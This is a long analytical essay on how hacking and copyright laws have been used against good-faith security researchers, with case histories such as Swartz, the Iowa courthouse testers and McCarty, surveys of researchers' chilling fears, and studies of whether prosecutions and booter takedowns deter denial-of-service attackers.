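The judges never decided whether his conduct was a crime. In a footnote about New Jersey's law, they observed that prosecutors had offered no evidence that the slurper got past a password or any other barrier in code. They wrote that it had collected information that AT&T "unintentionally published". Prosecutors could answer that guessing twenty-digit serial numbers resembles guessing passwords, and that the program had to pose as an iPad. The footnote is more convincing, because AT&T used the numbers to save its customers typing rather than to check who they were.

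### Aaron Swartz and JSTOR

Aaron Swartz was a programmer and campaigner who had helped create some of the web's basic technology as a young teenager. From September 2010 he used the network of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to download articles in bulk from JSTOR, a non-profit archive of academic journals. He held a fellowship at Harvard but was not a member of MIT. In January 2011 network staff found a laptop connected to the network in a basement wiring closet, under a cardboard box. Two days later MIT police and a Secret Service agent arrested him.

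The downloads led JSTOR to cut off all of MIT for three days, according to MIT's *Report to the President*. The indictment alleged that the downloads also brought down some of JSTOR's servers, and that Swartz returned with new methods each time JSTOR and MIT blocked him. He downloaded about 4.75 million articles in all. JSTOR's president feared that if the articles spread online, publishers might stop trusting the archive and it might not survive.

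JSTOR nevertheless settled with Swartz in June 2011. According to *Report to the President* (Abelson, Diamond and colleagues, 2013), the review MIT commissioned after his death, Swartz handed over the data, certified that he had made no copies, and paid $1,500 in damages and $25,000 for legal fees and costs. JSTOR's lawyers then told prosecutors that JSTOR would prefer no charges. MIT told them it was not seeking punishment, but did not oppose a jail sentence and otherwise stayed neutral.

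A state case collapsed because federal prosecutors would not give local prosecutors evidence that Massachusetts law required the local prosecutors to share with the defence. The federal case went ahead. In July 2011 a grand jury indicted Swartz on one count of wire fraud and three under the CFAA. The US attorney, Carmen Ortiz, said in the Justice Department's *Alleged Hacker Charged with Stealing Over Four Million Documents from MIT Network* (2011) that "stealing is stealing whether you use a computer command or a crowbar." She added that it made no difference to the victim whether the thief sold the goods or gave them away. Prosecutors alleged that Swartz meant to put much of the archive on file-sharing sites.

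In September 2012 a second indictment split the same conduct into thirteen counts. Wire fraud carried up to 20 years and each CFAA count up to five, so the theoretical maximum sentence rose from 35 years (20 + 3 × 5) to 95 (2 × 20 + 11 × 5). Sentences under the federal guidelines depend little on the number of counts and more on the value of what the defendant tried to take. On that basis, Abelson and colleagues thought he realistically faced about seven years if a jury convicted him.

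Prosecutors offered much less in return for a guilty plea. They said their first offer was three months in prison, while one of Swartz's lawyers said it was thirteen. Later offers allowed for up to six months, but Swartz rejected every offer. His lawyers said that prosecutors always insisted on a felony conviction and never agreed to guarantee that he would stay out of jail.

Swartz killed himself on 11 January 2013, at age 26, before any trial. Abelson and colleagues wrote that only he knew why. Prosecutors dropped the case after his death.

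In *Statement Of United States Attorney Carmen M. Ortiz*, issued after Aaron Swartz's death, Ortiz said that her office had acted appropriately. She said that prosecutors had recognised that there was no evidence of personal financial gain and that his conduct did not deserve the severe sentences the law allowed, so they had proposed to recommend six months in a low-security prison and left his lawyers free to ask for probation. This answers the charge that prosecutors wanted to lock him up for decades, but not the complaint about the gap between six months and seven years, which puts heavy pressure on any defendant to plead guilty, even one with a good defence. It is also hard to see why a second indictment needed thirteen felonies if six months was the right sentence.

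Swartz did not want money and probably did not want to damage anything. Whether he wanted to steal depends on whether copying articles to share them is theft, and he and Ortiz disagreed about that.

### The Iowa courthouse

Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn had permission. They worked for Coalfire, a security company hired by the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, to test its computers and buildings by behaving like criminals. In September 2019 they set off an alarm inside the Dallas County Courthouse. Deputies came, read their authorisation papers and seemed satisfied. According to a statement by their lawyer, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026), six officers had told the two men they were free to go when the sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and had them arrested within a minute.

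The initial charge was felony burglary. According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026), Leonard insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that nobody else could authorise such a test. Prosecutors reduced the charge to a misdemeanour and dropped it in January 2020. Coalfire (2020) said in a press release that the sheriff had clearly intended to protect the county and the state.

The two men sued for wrongful arrest and defamation, and settled in January 2026 for $600,000. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), they said the settlement confirmed that their work had been authorised and professional. A settlement cannot confirm that, because defendants often pay to avoid a trial, and the terms Diaz described were only money in return for dropping the lawsuit. The men's written authorisation is better evidence. Slashdot's *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters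 It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security* quotes an Ars Technica report that it came from the Judicial Branch.

Leonard's objection had some basis. The state's courts used the building, but the county owned it, and the Judicial Branch had not warned local police because a warning would have spoiled the test. Diaz called the dispute a turf war and said the Judicial Branch hired lawyers and distanced itself from the two men once they were in trouble. A tester can therefore have signed permission and still go to jail if someone other than the signer was also entitled to refuse. The same problem arises with computer systems whenever one company owns the data and another owns the server.

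### Trouble after exposing a flaw

In 2002 Stefan Puffer, a computer security analyst in Houston, showed a county official and a newspaper reporter how easily an outsider could join the wireless network of the Harris County district clerk, who keeps the court records. He needed only a laptop and a wireless card. Federal prosecutors charged him with two CFAA offences and put the county's loss at $5,000, then the minimum for the damage offence. In 2003 a jury acquitted him after about fifteen minutes.

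Bret McDanel worked for Tornado Development, a Californian web-based messaging company, and had complained of a flaw that could let outsiders read customers' messages. In 2000, some months after leaving, he discovered that Tornado still had not fixed it, and he emailed about 5,600 of its customers to tell them. Prosecutors charged him with intentionally damaging Tornado's system, arguing that revealing the flaw had impaired the system's integrity. A judge convicted him and sentenced him to 16 months in prison. During his appeal the government conceded that the conviction was wrong, and the Ninth Circuit reversed it, but he had already served the sentence.

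Under the prosecutors' original theory, anyone who published a security warning could be guilty of damaging the product. Tornado had a real grievance, because an email to thousands of customers may also reach someone who will exploit the flaw. But that risk is a reason to wait before publishing, which McDanel had done for months.

In 2005 Eric McCarty, a network administrator in San Diego, found that he could type database commands into the login page of the University of Southern California's online application system. The database held the details of about 275,000 applicants. He copied seven people's records as proof and told a journalist, who told the university. The university closed the site for about ten days and estimated its costs at $140,000. McCarty pleaded guilty to a CFAA offence. In 2007 a judge sentenced him to six months of home detention and three years of probation, and ordered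 him to pay about $37,000. The prosecutor argued that finding a flaw gave him no right to take applicants' records. That is a better reason than most for prosecuting someone who meant no harm, although seven records is close to the least that would have convinced a sceptical university.

Josh Renaud, a journalist and web developer at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, discovered in 2021 that a Missouri state website was sending teachers' social security numbers to every visitor's browser, hidden in the page's code. His newspaper told the education department and held the story until the department had taken the page down. The governor, Mike Parson, called him a hacker, referred the matter to the county prosecutor and said the incident might cost the state $50 million. The prosecutor declined to bring charges in February 2022, after a police investigation of about four months.

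In Germany the same year, a freelance programmer looking into a fault for a retailer found that the retailer's software, made by a company named Modern Solution, connected to that company's database with a password anyone could read in the program file. The password opened the records of some 700,000 shoppers. He told Modern Solution, and the flaw soon became public. Police searched his home and took his equipment.

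German law makes it a crime to gain access to specially protected data by overcoming the protection. A local court in Jülich at first refused to try a man charged under this law, reasoning that a readable password protected nothing. A higher court in Aachen disagreed and sent the case back, and in January 2024 the Jülich court fined him €3,000. The Aachen court upheld the conviction that November. In July 2025 the Cologne Higher Regional Court rejected his last ordinary appeal, leaving only the Federal Constitutional Court.

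In October 2022, computer science students at the University of Malta found a flaw in FreeHour, a popular student timetable app. They emailed the company, gave it three months before they would publish the flaw, and asked whether they might qualify for a reward. The company went to the authorities. In November police arrested the students, strip-searched them and seized their computers. Prosecutors later charged three students and a lecturer who had helped them. In 2025 the government moved to have all four pardoned, before any court had reached a verdict.

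The students' email followed the standard form of coordinated disclosure. To an owner who has never heard of the practice, a deadline next to a question about money can look like blackmail. The students would have lost little by leaving out the question about a reward, and they might have avoided a lot of trouble.

### The case for prosecuting

Even when an intruder means no harm, the system's owner has to pay for an investigation. Intel had to find out what Schwartz had copied, and the University of Southern California had to assume that someone else might have found the flaw before McCarty. Investigators can seldom determine motive from logs. Cuthbert typed the same characters an attacker would, and a password-cracking program looks the same whether the person running it is writing a report or planning a theft.

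This is a strong argument for calling the police, but a weaker one for charging someone months later. By then the police have usually interviewed the suspect and examined his computers, so they know much more than the log shows. In Cuthbert's case, the prosecutors accepted before the verdict that he had meant no harm, but continued the prosecution.

A claim of good faith can also be a pretext. If good faith were a complete defence, a thief could keep a half-written vulnerability report on his laptop as cover in case of a search. Fishman believed that Auernheimer had made up his public-spirited motive afterwards, and the jury had some evidence for that. One fairly good test for prosecutors is whether the person told anyone before being caught. McCarty, Renaud, the Maltese students and the German programmer all passed it, but Schwartz did not. Auernheimer passed only in part, since he told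 journalists and left them to tell AT&T.

It is harder to argue that research was a pretext when the person took very little data. Renaud needed to look at only a few teachers' numbers to confirm the flaw. Someone who copies a whole database has more to explain, whatever he says in his email.

### Complaints, costs and verdicts

| Case | Who set it going | What cost the authorities or the owner claimed | How it ended |
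|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz, 1993 | Intel | About $70,000, including lawyers' fees | Three convictions, which survived appeal; expunged in 2007 |
| McDanel, 2000 | Tornado | Harm from customers learning of the flaw | Conviction reversed after a 16-month sentence |
| Puffer, 2002 | Harris County | $5,000 | Acquittal |
| Cuthbert, 2004 | BT | The judge refused damages | Conviction, £400 fine |
| McCarty, 2005 | University of Southern California | $140,000, of which he had to pay about $37,000 | Guilty plea, home detention |
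| Auernheimer, 2010 | Federal investigators, after press reports | $73,162 | Conviction overturned after about a year in prison |
| Swartz, 2010 | MIT called the police, but neither it nor JSTOR asked for charges | $1,500 in damages and $25,000 for lawyers, by settlement | Dropped after his death |
| Coalfire testers, 2019 | County sheriff | None | Dropped; the testers received $600,000 |
| Renaud, 2021 | Governor of Missouri | Up to $50 million | No charge |
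| Modern Solution, 2021 | The company | None needed for the offence | Conviction, €3,000 fine |
| FreeHour, 2022 | The company | None needed for the offence | Pardon |

Prosecutors filed charges in ten of the eleven cases and won convictions in six. Four of those convictions stood, counting Schwartz's, and none of the four led to a prison term. The other two convicted defendants, McDanel and Auernheimer, served time in prison before appeal courts threw out their convictions.

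The complaint usually came from the organisation whose weakness the person had exposed. Such an organisation has an interest in protecting its customers, but also in presenting its own mistake as a crime by the person who found it. Missouri's governor is the clearest example, because the state itself had sent the numbers to every visitor to its website. Even when the owner had no complaint, a case could still go ahead. Prosecutors pursued Swartz after JSTOR said it would prefer no charges, and the sheriff in Iowa arrested two men whom the state's courts had hired.

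The costs are hard to compare because each victim calculated its own and courts tend to accept such figures with little scrutiny, as Pfefferkorn observes in *Shooting the Messenger* (2022). She adds that a company treats the repair as an ordinary business cost when it finds a flaw itself, but can try to make an outsider pay if he reports it. She borrows a comparison with someone who walks through a doorway that has no lock, warns the owner, and is billed for installing one.

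Pfefferkorn's criticism applies to repairs, but it is less persuasive about the cost of finding out what an intruder did, which the owner would not have had without the intrusion. In several of these cases, much of the bill was for neither repairs nor investigation. JSTOR's legal fees and costs were nearly seventeen times its damages, and Intel wanted Schwartz to pay for lawyers it may not have needed.

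None of these totals measures how often the law punishes harmless people, because famous cases are not a representative sample. A case becomes famous when the defendant is sympathetic, the owner looks foolish or an appeal produces new law. Reporters have little reason to write about a thief who pleads guilty, or a company that thanks a researcher and fixes the flaw. They may never hear of a researcher who goes quiet after getting a lawyer's letter. Much of what the public knows about these cases also comes from people on one side, such as Sommer and Diaz. A better estimate would start from a full list of convictions and count the offenders who meant no harm. Crawford (2021), in *The Computer Misuse Act and Hackers*, started from convictions under the British Act, but even a complete list of convictions would leave out Renaud, Puffer and the Iowa testers.

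## Evidence that legal risk silences researchers

An owner can silence a researcher with a lawyer's letter or a civil court order, without involving a prosecutor, as a team at Princeton, three students at MIT and a researcher in Columbus, Ohio, found.

### Letters and court orders

In 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to break its new copy protection. A team led by Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten succeeded, and a workshop in Pittsburgh accepted the team's paper about it for April 2001.

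On 9 April Oppenheim, a lawyer for the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), wrote to Felten, Princeton officials and the workshop's organiser, who worked for the Navy (Oppenheim, 2001, *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*). Everyone who took up the challenge had clicked to accept an agreement. Oppenheim, quoted in Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*, argued that it barred them from disclosing what they learned. He said anyone who did so could face action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that restricts breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works.

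On 26 April Felten read a statement at the workshop instead of the paper. Felten (2001) said that the reviewers had recommended the paper enthusiastically, but that the RIAA, the SDMI Foundation and the company Verance had threatened to sue. By then somebody had leaked the letter and a website had posted the whole paper, so the threat stopped the researchers from discussing something anyone could read. The industry later backed off, and the team presented its work at another conference that August (Slashdot, *Felten & Co. Present SDMI Findings, Finally*).

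Felten also became a plaintiff in a lawsuit that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, brought against the DMCA. A federal judge dismissed it in November 2001, after the industry had said it would not sue. The industry's statement spared Felten's team, but the court never ruled on whether the threat had any legal basis, so the case gave no guidance to researchers who later got similar letters.

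In August 2008 three MIT students planned a talk at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, on how to forge fares on Boston's subway. Their advertisement began "Want free subway rides for life?" Two days before the talk, the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority sued them under the CFAA, and at a Saturday hearing a judge ordered them not to give out information that would help anyone get around the fare system. Ten days later a second judge refused to extend the order. He thought the CFAA provision at issue covered sending harmful code to a computer, not speaking to an audience.

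The students won, but only after the convention had ended. Judges grant such temporary orders quickly, before hearing the full case, to prevent harm that money could not repair later. A ten-day order amounts to a ban for someone due to speak on Sunday. The order also failed to keep the information secret, because the convention had already handed out the slides on a disc and the authority's own court papers included a confidential report that the students had written for it.

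In July 2024 a criminal gang named Rhysida broke into the city of Columbus's computers and demanded nearly $2 million for 6.5 terabytes of stolen data. The mayor said that the files were encrypted or corrupted. Connor Goodwolf, a security researcher who lived in the city, found them on the dark web and told a local television station that they contained driving-licence details and records about crime victims. According to *Research Threats*, an archive run by the advocacy group disclose.io, the city obtained a restraining order that stopped him discussing the stolen data. It also sued him for at least $25,000, alleging criminal acts, invasion of privacy, negligence and conversion (treating someone else's property as one's own).

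The city had a fair reason to worry about victims' records spreading further, but the order silenced a man who was telling residents that the gang had already put those records online.

The strength of the legal claim did not decide any of these disputes. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, so winning in court can cost a researcher with an excellent defence more than keeping quiet, while the sender of a legal threat pays only for a letter. If the letter also reaches the researcher's employer or a conference organiser, people with less reason to care about the paper get a say in whether to publish it.

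Researchers can feel threatened by a company's statement even if it names no one. In May 2026 a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse published several unpatched flaws in Windows, with working attack code. Microsoft objected, correctly, that this broke its process for coordinated disclosure, and issued a statement that mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit and possible co-operation with the police against people who facilitate cybercrime. Many security researchers took this as a threat. Microsoft later said that it did not intend to pursue legal action solely over legitimate research.

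*Research Threats* listed 75 incidents by July 2026, but that count is a poor measure of the problem. The Missouri governor's accusation against a journalist appears twice, and at least one entry, about the chip designer Arm, is a dispute over the use of a company's name in web addresses. The count also misses any letter that silenced its recipient so completely that the threat never became public.

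### Interviews with 36 researchers

To learn about cases that don't become public, Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, interviewed 36 researchers with experience of legal risk in Britain or the United States. The researchers described 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. Park and Thomas also interviewed eight professionals, including lawyers, who had together supported thousands of researchers. Sunoo Park, who trained as a computer scientist and a lawyer, also co-wrote the 2024 guide to researchers' legal risks. The interviews took 54 hours and ran from November 2024 to January 2026, according to *Above the Parapets*, an account by disclose.io. That group has a stake in the study because Park and Thomas recommend its services to companies.

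Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) report in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* that some researchers abandoned projects because of legal risk, some kept findings to themselves, and some avoided whole areas of research. One told Park and Thomas, "I just bowed and pulled the talk, simple as that." Others carried on despite the risk, and some felt a duty to report flaws they had found by accident.

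The threats harmed people as well as their projects. One participant could not eat while facing threats over research done in graduate school, and another spent many months in prison. The emotions participants mentioned most often were fear, worry, stress and frustration.

Many threats appear to be bluffs. One lawyer told Park and Thomas that vendors often backed down as soon as the researcher had a lawyer. This suggests that threats work best on researchers who have no one to ask for legal advice. Researchers who hired their own lawyers were overwhelmingly glad they had, while those who relied on their institutions had very mixed experiences. One participant said that a university's lawyers "are there to protect the university". People who had worked in both universities and industry generally felt safer in industry.

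### The small print

Participants named contract law far more often than any other source of legal risk. The CFAA came next, followed by the DMCA, defamation, the CMA and fraud. To test an online service, researchers usually have to open an account and accept the terms of service, some of which forbid independent testing or restrict what users may publish about the service. One participant remarked that reading the terms would not stop a real attacker.

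Nobody can go to prison for breach of contract, so the order in which people mentioned these laws is weak evidence of how much each one frightened them. Pisaniello and colleagues also warn that their material does not support numerical comparisons. But the gap between contract and everything else was wide, which makes sense because almost everyone has clicked "I agree" and few people expect the FBI to call over a routine test.

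The other risks on the list have little to do with breaking into systems. Researchers can be accused of fraud for opening accounts under invented identities, for example to see which advertisements a platform shows to different people. They can be accused of defamation when a system's owner says that a published finding is false. In Poland, the train manufacturer Newag sued the researchers who had reported software locks that stopped its trains from running after other companies had serviced them. *Research Threats* lists Newag's claims as copyright infringement, unfair competition and defamation.

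So a narrower hacking law would not remove the worry researchers name most often. Researchers' lawyers have found ways to dispute the reach of website terms, as Xiao and Sellars note, but the full effect of those arguments is not yet clear. The DMCA now has an exemption for good-faith security research, but it is temporary, and some of Park and Thomas's participants still did not feel safe relying on it.

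Contracts can also restrict people whom a company has invited to report flaws. The security writer Schneier, in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, recommends a talk in which Kendra Albert, Park's co-author on the guide, argued that the agreements now attached to vulnerability reporting silence researchers while letting companies leave the flaws unfixed. Coordinated disclosure delays publication to give the owner time to repair a flaw, but an agreement that forbids publication removes the pressure to repair it.

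### Stockpiling

Some researchers Park and Thomas interviewed had kept flaws secret because they feared what would happen if they reported them. Pisaniello and colleagues call this stockpiling. EFF's *Coders' Rights Project* warns that a report can incriminate the person who makes it.

When a researcher stays silent, the product keeps its flaw, its users do not know about it, and somebody else may find it. The researcher also holds information worth stealing or buying. Three participants described offers of "life-changing money" for their stockpiles and their silence, sometimes from people they could not identify. One refused but admitted having thought hard about it, because the money would have let the whole family move to a safer neighbourhood.

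A stockpile of unreported flaws can last for years. *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) quotes a researcher who "sat on a vuln for a decade". It also cites an estimate by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that flaws unknown to the software's maker survive for 6.9 years on average.

*Above the Parapets* says that stockpiling "is happening at scale". Its 36 interviews can't establish the scale, but they do establish that stockpiling happens and that outsiders know whom to approach, which is still worrying.

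By making flaws easier to find, artificial intelligence may give a researcher who keeps one secret less reason to hope that nobody else will discover it. *Above the Parapets* mentions that Anthropic, an AI company, reported 1,596 flaws that its Claude Mythos model had found in 281 open-source projects. Developers had patched 97 of them at the time. But the same figures suggest that many flaws now stay open because developers haven't got round to fixing them, not because researchers fear the law.

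### The DataBreaches.net survey

For *Under Pressure*, Dissent Doe and Whittaker (2026) asked more people shorter questions. Dissent Doe is the pseudonym of the journalist behind DataBreaches.net, a news site about data leaks, and Zack Whittaker writes a security newsletter. They advertised an online survey through their own sites and social media from 20 December 2025 to 18 January 2026, and 112 people replied, including 90 researchers and 22 journalists.

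Of the 112 people, 86 (77%) had been threatened over their work. Just over half of the 112, about 59 people, had received a legal threat, either personally or through an employer. Dissent Doe and Whittaker also put legal threats at 69%, which makes sense only as a share of the 86. Most of the legal threats did not reach court. Of the people who received one, 79% reported a verbal or indirect threat and 69% a formal demand or letter, but only 8%, about five people, reported a lawsuit.

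In the survey, 63% of those who had received a legal threat did not retract or change their work, which Dissent Doe and Whittaker call encouraging. About 22 people did retract or change something. Some had no lawyer or employer behind them, and in other cases the employer made the decision. One news outlet withdrew a story to avoid having to reveal a source in court. Some of the changes may have been justified, since companies' complaints about errors are occasionally correct.

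Legal threats seem to have worked better than threats from criminals. Among researchers whom criminals had threatened, 85% did not change their findings, although some had received death threats. One likely reason is that legal threats are more credible. Twenty-five people reported threats of violence against themselves or their families, but only six found them credible. A company with a law firm can clearly carry out its threats. The groups are small, and only the 63% figure includes journalists.

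Of all 112 respondents, 49 (44%) said fear of threats had affected their work at some point, including some who had never received a threat. The question covered threats from criminals as well as lawyers, so the answers don't show how much of the 44% is due to the law.

The 63% and 44% figures are compatible. The first covers people who had already done the work when the letter arrived, since they needed something to retract. Fear affects people earlier, when they choose a subject or decide whether to start. One journalist who had never received a threat from a criminal wrote of avoiding certain subjects for fear of retaliation, and would count only in the second figure.

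### Earlier attempts to measure the problem

In 2016 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a survey of about 400 security researchers by a working group it had convened. Sixty per cent cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a flaw. Yet 92% said they generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, and those who had gone public instead mostly blamed poor communication. Fear of legal action was common but had not stopped most of them from reporting flaws, and better communication from vendors might have helped as much as promises not to sue.

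Gamero-Garrido and colleagues tested how companies respond when a researcher asks permission first. They recruited two academics and two independent researchers, all with good reputations, to write to 75 makers of consumer electronics and software. Each request named one product and asked for permission to test it and to bypass its security if necessary. About half of the requests mentioned the DMCA.

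Thirty-nine of the companies that Gamero-Garrido and colleagues asked for permission never replied. Fifteen gave permission, nearly always with conditions. Four wanted editorial control over the eventual report, and two required a non-disclosure agreement. Five refused, including one that said it allowed only hacks it sponsored. The rest stopped replying or wanted a telephone call, which the researchers would not make because they could not standardise it. They then excluded the companies that had insisted on a call and those they could not be sure they had reached. Among the remaining companies, academics got permission from 13 of 33 and independent researchers from two of 20. Mentioning the DMCA made no reliable difference.

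A company's silence leaves the researcher with the same legal risk as before, though it is not a threat, and some of these emails may have landed in a spam folder. A refusal can leave her worse off, because she can no longer say she thought the owner would not mind. This may be why few researchers seem to ask for permission.

Three researchers agreed to take part in the study and then withdrew. Two of them were nervous about sending even a polite email asking for permission, because they feared retribution from companies they dealt with regularly, some of which paid for their research.

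The same team invited 1,369 vulnerability researchers, found through public mailing lists, to take a survey, and 110 gave usable answers. About half had at some time feared legal action over their research, and 22% had received a legal threat, but only two had ever been defendants in court.

Of those who had feared legal action, 52.7% (about 29 people, or roughly a quarter of the whole sample) said the fear had led them to change or drop a project. More than 15 of them had given up on particular targets. Others destroyed their notes or released their findings anonymously.

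In another question, over 38% of the sample agreed that legal concerns had kept them from studying some target. Respondents were one and a half times as likely to agree strongly with this reason as with the others offered, such as a lack of time or computing equipment. Oddly, a quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action also said that legal concerns had made them avoid a target. Avoiding the target may be why they had not feared legal action.

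| Survey | Finding | Share | Group that the share describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, 2017 | Had feared legal action | 49% | All respondents |
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, 2017 | Changed or dropped a project out of fear | 53% | Those who had feared legal action |
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, 2017 | Had received a legal threat | 22% | All respondents |
| Dissent Doe and Whittaker, 2026 | Had received a legal threat | About 53% | All respondents, including 22 journalists |
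| Dissent Doe and Whittaker, 2026 | Did not retract or change their work | 63% | Those who had received a legal threat |
| Dissent Doe and Whittaker, 2026 | Fear of any threat, legal or criminal, affected their work | 44% | All respondents, including 22 journalists |

The rise from 22% to 53% is not good evidence of a trend, because Dissent Doe and Whittaker advertised their survey as being about threats, which probably attracted people who had received some. The 2017 invitation mentioned only the "challenges" that researchers face.

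*The Cyber*, an early white paper from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit that campaigns on digital rights, reported that the staff's first interviews had revealed "a real chill" on research. It also described prosecutions of researchers as "extremely rare". The staff knew of only one prosecution for security research, Andrew Auernheimer's. There had been others, including Bret McDanel's and Eric McCarty's, but prosecutions were still rare. Researchers feared them anyway, and could not be sure how rare they were because nobody published the number of investigations. The white paper noted that companies also used the CFAA's civil provision to intimidate people.

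In 2018 Joseph Lorenzo Hall and Stan Adams reported on CDT's interviews with 20 researchers, some of them suggested by earlier interviewees. According to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*, the researchers were often unsure which access the CFAA allowed. Some used intermediaries to report flaws, and others never published. They also misunderstood some of what the law forbade, so better advice might have removed part of the fear without any change in the law. Gizmodo quotes the study as saying that disclosing flaws was "a common thread" in nearly every documented case of researchers suffering for their work.

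The same interviews contain the best evidence that legal risk does some good. The researchers avoided collecting data from other people's computers, tried not to cause damage, and labelled their network scans so that the owners could see who was scanning them and why. Hall and Adams thought many of these habits matched what the CFAA demands. A law that encouraged such care would be serving its purpose, though the researchers may have acted on ethical grounds alone.

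Lawyers can also restrain an institution before anyone complains. New America, a Washington think tank that tested consumer products for security and privacy, admitted in *Cybersecurity Research Should Not Be A Crime* that worries about the CFAA and the DMCA had limited what it tested and which findings it published. New America campaigns for reform, so it had a reason to tell this story, but it was also in a good position to know its own decisions.

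### Has research gone underground?

All of these studies relied on volunteers, which biases the results in both directions, and nobody knows which bias is larger. People with a grievance are more likely to answer a survey about threats, which inflates the figures. Other people are less likely to answer, which lowers the figures. Those whom a threat scared out of the field no longer read its mailing lists, and those who have found flaws without reporting them have good reason not to discuss them with a stranger, even one who promises anonymity.

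Surveys cannot count research that nobody started. A graduate student who picks a safer thesis topic after talking with her supervisor may not remember five years later that legal risk influenced her choice.

These studies also had no comparison group. A study of the law's effect would ideally compare how many flaws two similar groups of researchers reported, with one group under less legal risk. The Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith research offered a chance to do something close to this, by asking the same people before and after the change. None of the studies did so, perhaps partly because it is hard to know in advance that a policy is coming.

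A more basic problem is that the surveys did not require respondents who dropped a project out of fear to say whether the project was sensible. If a researcher gave up a plan to test a working hospital's live system, the law deterred something dangerous, but the surveys count that decision the same as a decision to leave a harmless app alone.

Even so, in every study some researchers said legal risk was one reason they gave up projects, hid findings or reported them anonymously. The studies used different methods and reached different people over ten years. It is hard to believe that all of these people were mistaken about their own motives.

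Some people who find flaws now conceal the flaws or their own names, which supports critics' claim that hacking laws drive research "underground". There is almost no evidence that frightened researchers turn to crime or sell to criminals. Three people described offers, and Pisaniello and colleagues report only one of their answers, which was no. Anyone who had said yes would have been unlikely to volunteer for an interview. The surveys suggest that most researchers have not gone quiet. Most people in the 2026 survey who had ever received a legal threat stood by their work, and nearly all of those who answered the 2016 survey usually told the vendor about the flaws they found.

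The harm done by the minority of researchers who stay silent depends on which flaws they withhold. An unreported flaw in a forgotten game hardly matters, but one in a hospital's infusion pumps might matter more than a hundred reported flaws. Researchers can't explain which kind they are withholding without disclosing it.

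## Evidence that prosecution deters attackers

Silencing some researchers might be worth it if prosecution also deterred attackers. The best studies of deterrence mostly cover denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Researchers can count these attacks from outside, whereas a break-in may never be discovered. An attacker can flood a computer without entering it, so most of the evidence concerns a closely related offence, not unauthorised access itself.

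If attacks fall after an arrest, some attackers may have given up. Others may have moved to victims or services the researchers were not counting, or may be waiting for the police to lose interest.

### Countries that joined the Budapest Convention

The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime commits its members to outlaw a common list of computer offences and to help each other's police, for example by preserving stored data that another country needs as evidence. Hui, Kim and Wang (2017), in *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, studied denial-of-service attacks on 106 countries over 177 days between 2004 and 2008. They estimated that enforcing the treaty reduced attacks on a country by 11.8% on average.

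According to HKUST (2017), a summary from Hui's university in Hong Kong, the reduction was as much as 68.7% in countries that enforced the treaty in full. That figure depends on few countries, because only 23 of the 106 had signed, and 12 of those had made reservations, opting out of particular duties. Countries with reservations had no decline.

Attacks on countries outside the treaty rose, so some attackers had evidently switched to victims there. The worldwide fall was therefore smaller than the fall among members. This shift can also make comparisons between the two groups misleading. If ten attacks move from a member to a non-member, the gap between the two countries widens by twenty, but the total stays the same.

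Earlier, in *Cyber Attacks*, Wang and Kim (2009) used data on 62 countries from 2003 to 2007 and found that joining the treaty reduced the attacks launched from a country by about 16% to 25%. Attackers can choose new victims more easily than they can move abroad, so a drop in attacks from a country is better evidence that some people stopped than a drop in attacks on it. It is not conclusive, because attackers often work through hijacked computers in other countries.

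### Arrests, sentences and takedowns

A "booter" is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Some customers use booters to knock opponents out of online games, and teenagers have used them to disrupt school exams.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, measured how attacks changed after police acted against this market. Their data came from decoy servers that attackers mistook for machines they could use to amplify traffic. They modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for growth and school holidays, and found five periods when the actual number fell well below the model's prediction. They matched each period to an event in the news.

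The longest fall in attacks lasted 13 weeks. It began after HackForums, a large English-language hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised. The forum did this in October 2016, after its owner spoke by phone with an FBI agent. Stopping discussion may not have the same effect. Yue, Wang and Hui found in *See No Evil, Hear No Evil?* that more discussion of denial-of-service attacks on the same forum was associated with slightly fewer victims.

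In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests. Attacks stayed about a third below the expected level for ten weeks. Some customers moved to other booters, and the one large booter that survived took about 60% of the market. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), another paper on the operation, reports that many alternative booter sites remained. In March 2019 one of the seized booters reopened under a similar name, and attacks began to grow again.

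Police action may also have provoked some attackers. After Dutch police led the seizure of Webstresser, then the biggest booter, in April 2018, attacks fell by 21% worldwide but rose by 146% in the Netherlands for four weeks. Collier and colleagues think the extra Dutch attacks were reprisals.

They found the falls in attacks first and looked for causes afterwards. With more than a dozen police actions and court cases on their timeline, a fall could easily happen near one by chance. The differences between countries make coincidence less likely. The Webstresser seizure had clear effects in the United States and much of Europe but not in Russia, which seldom extradites its citizens.

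### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

Four years later, American, British and Dutch police ran a larger operation. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of 48 leading booters, about half of those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects using four separate counts of attacks and the record of visits to the seized sites. Some of the researchers had helped police choose the targets, which gave them good access but also some stake in the outcome.

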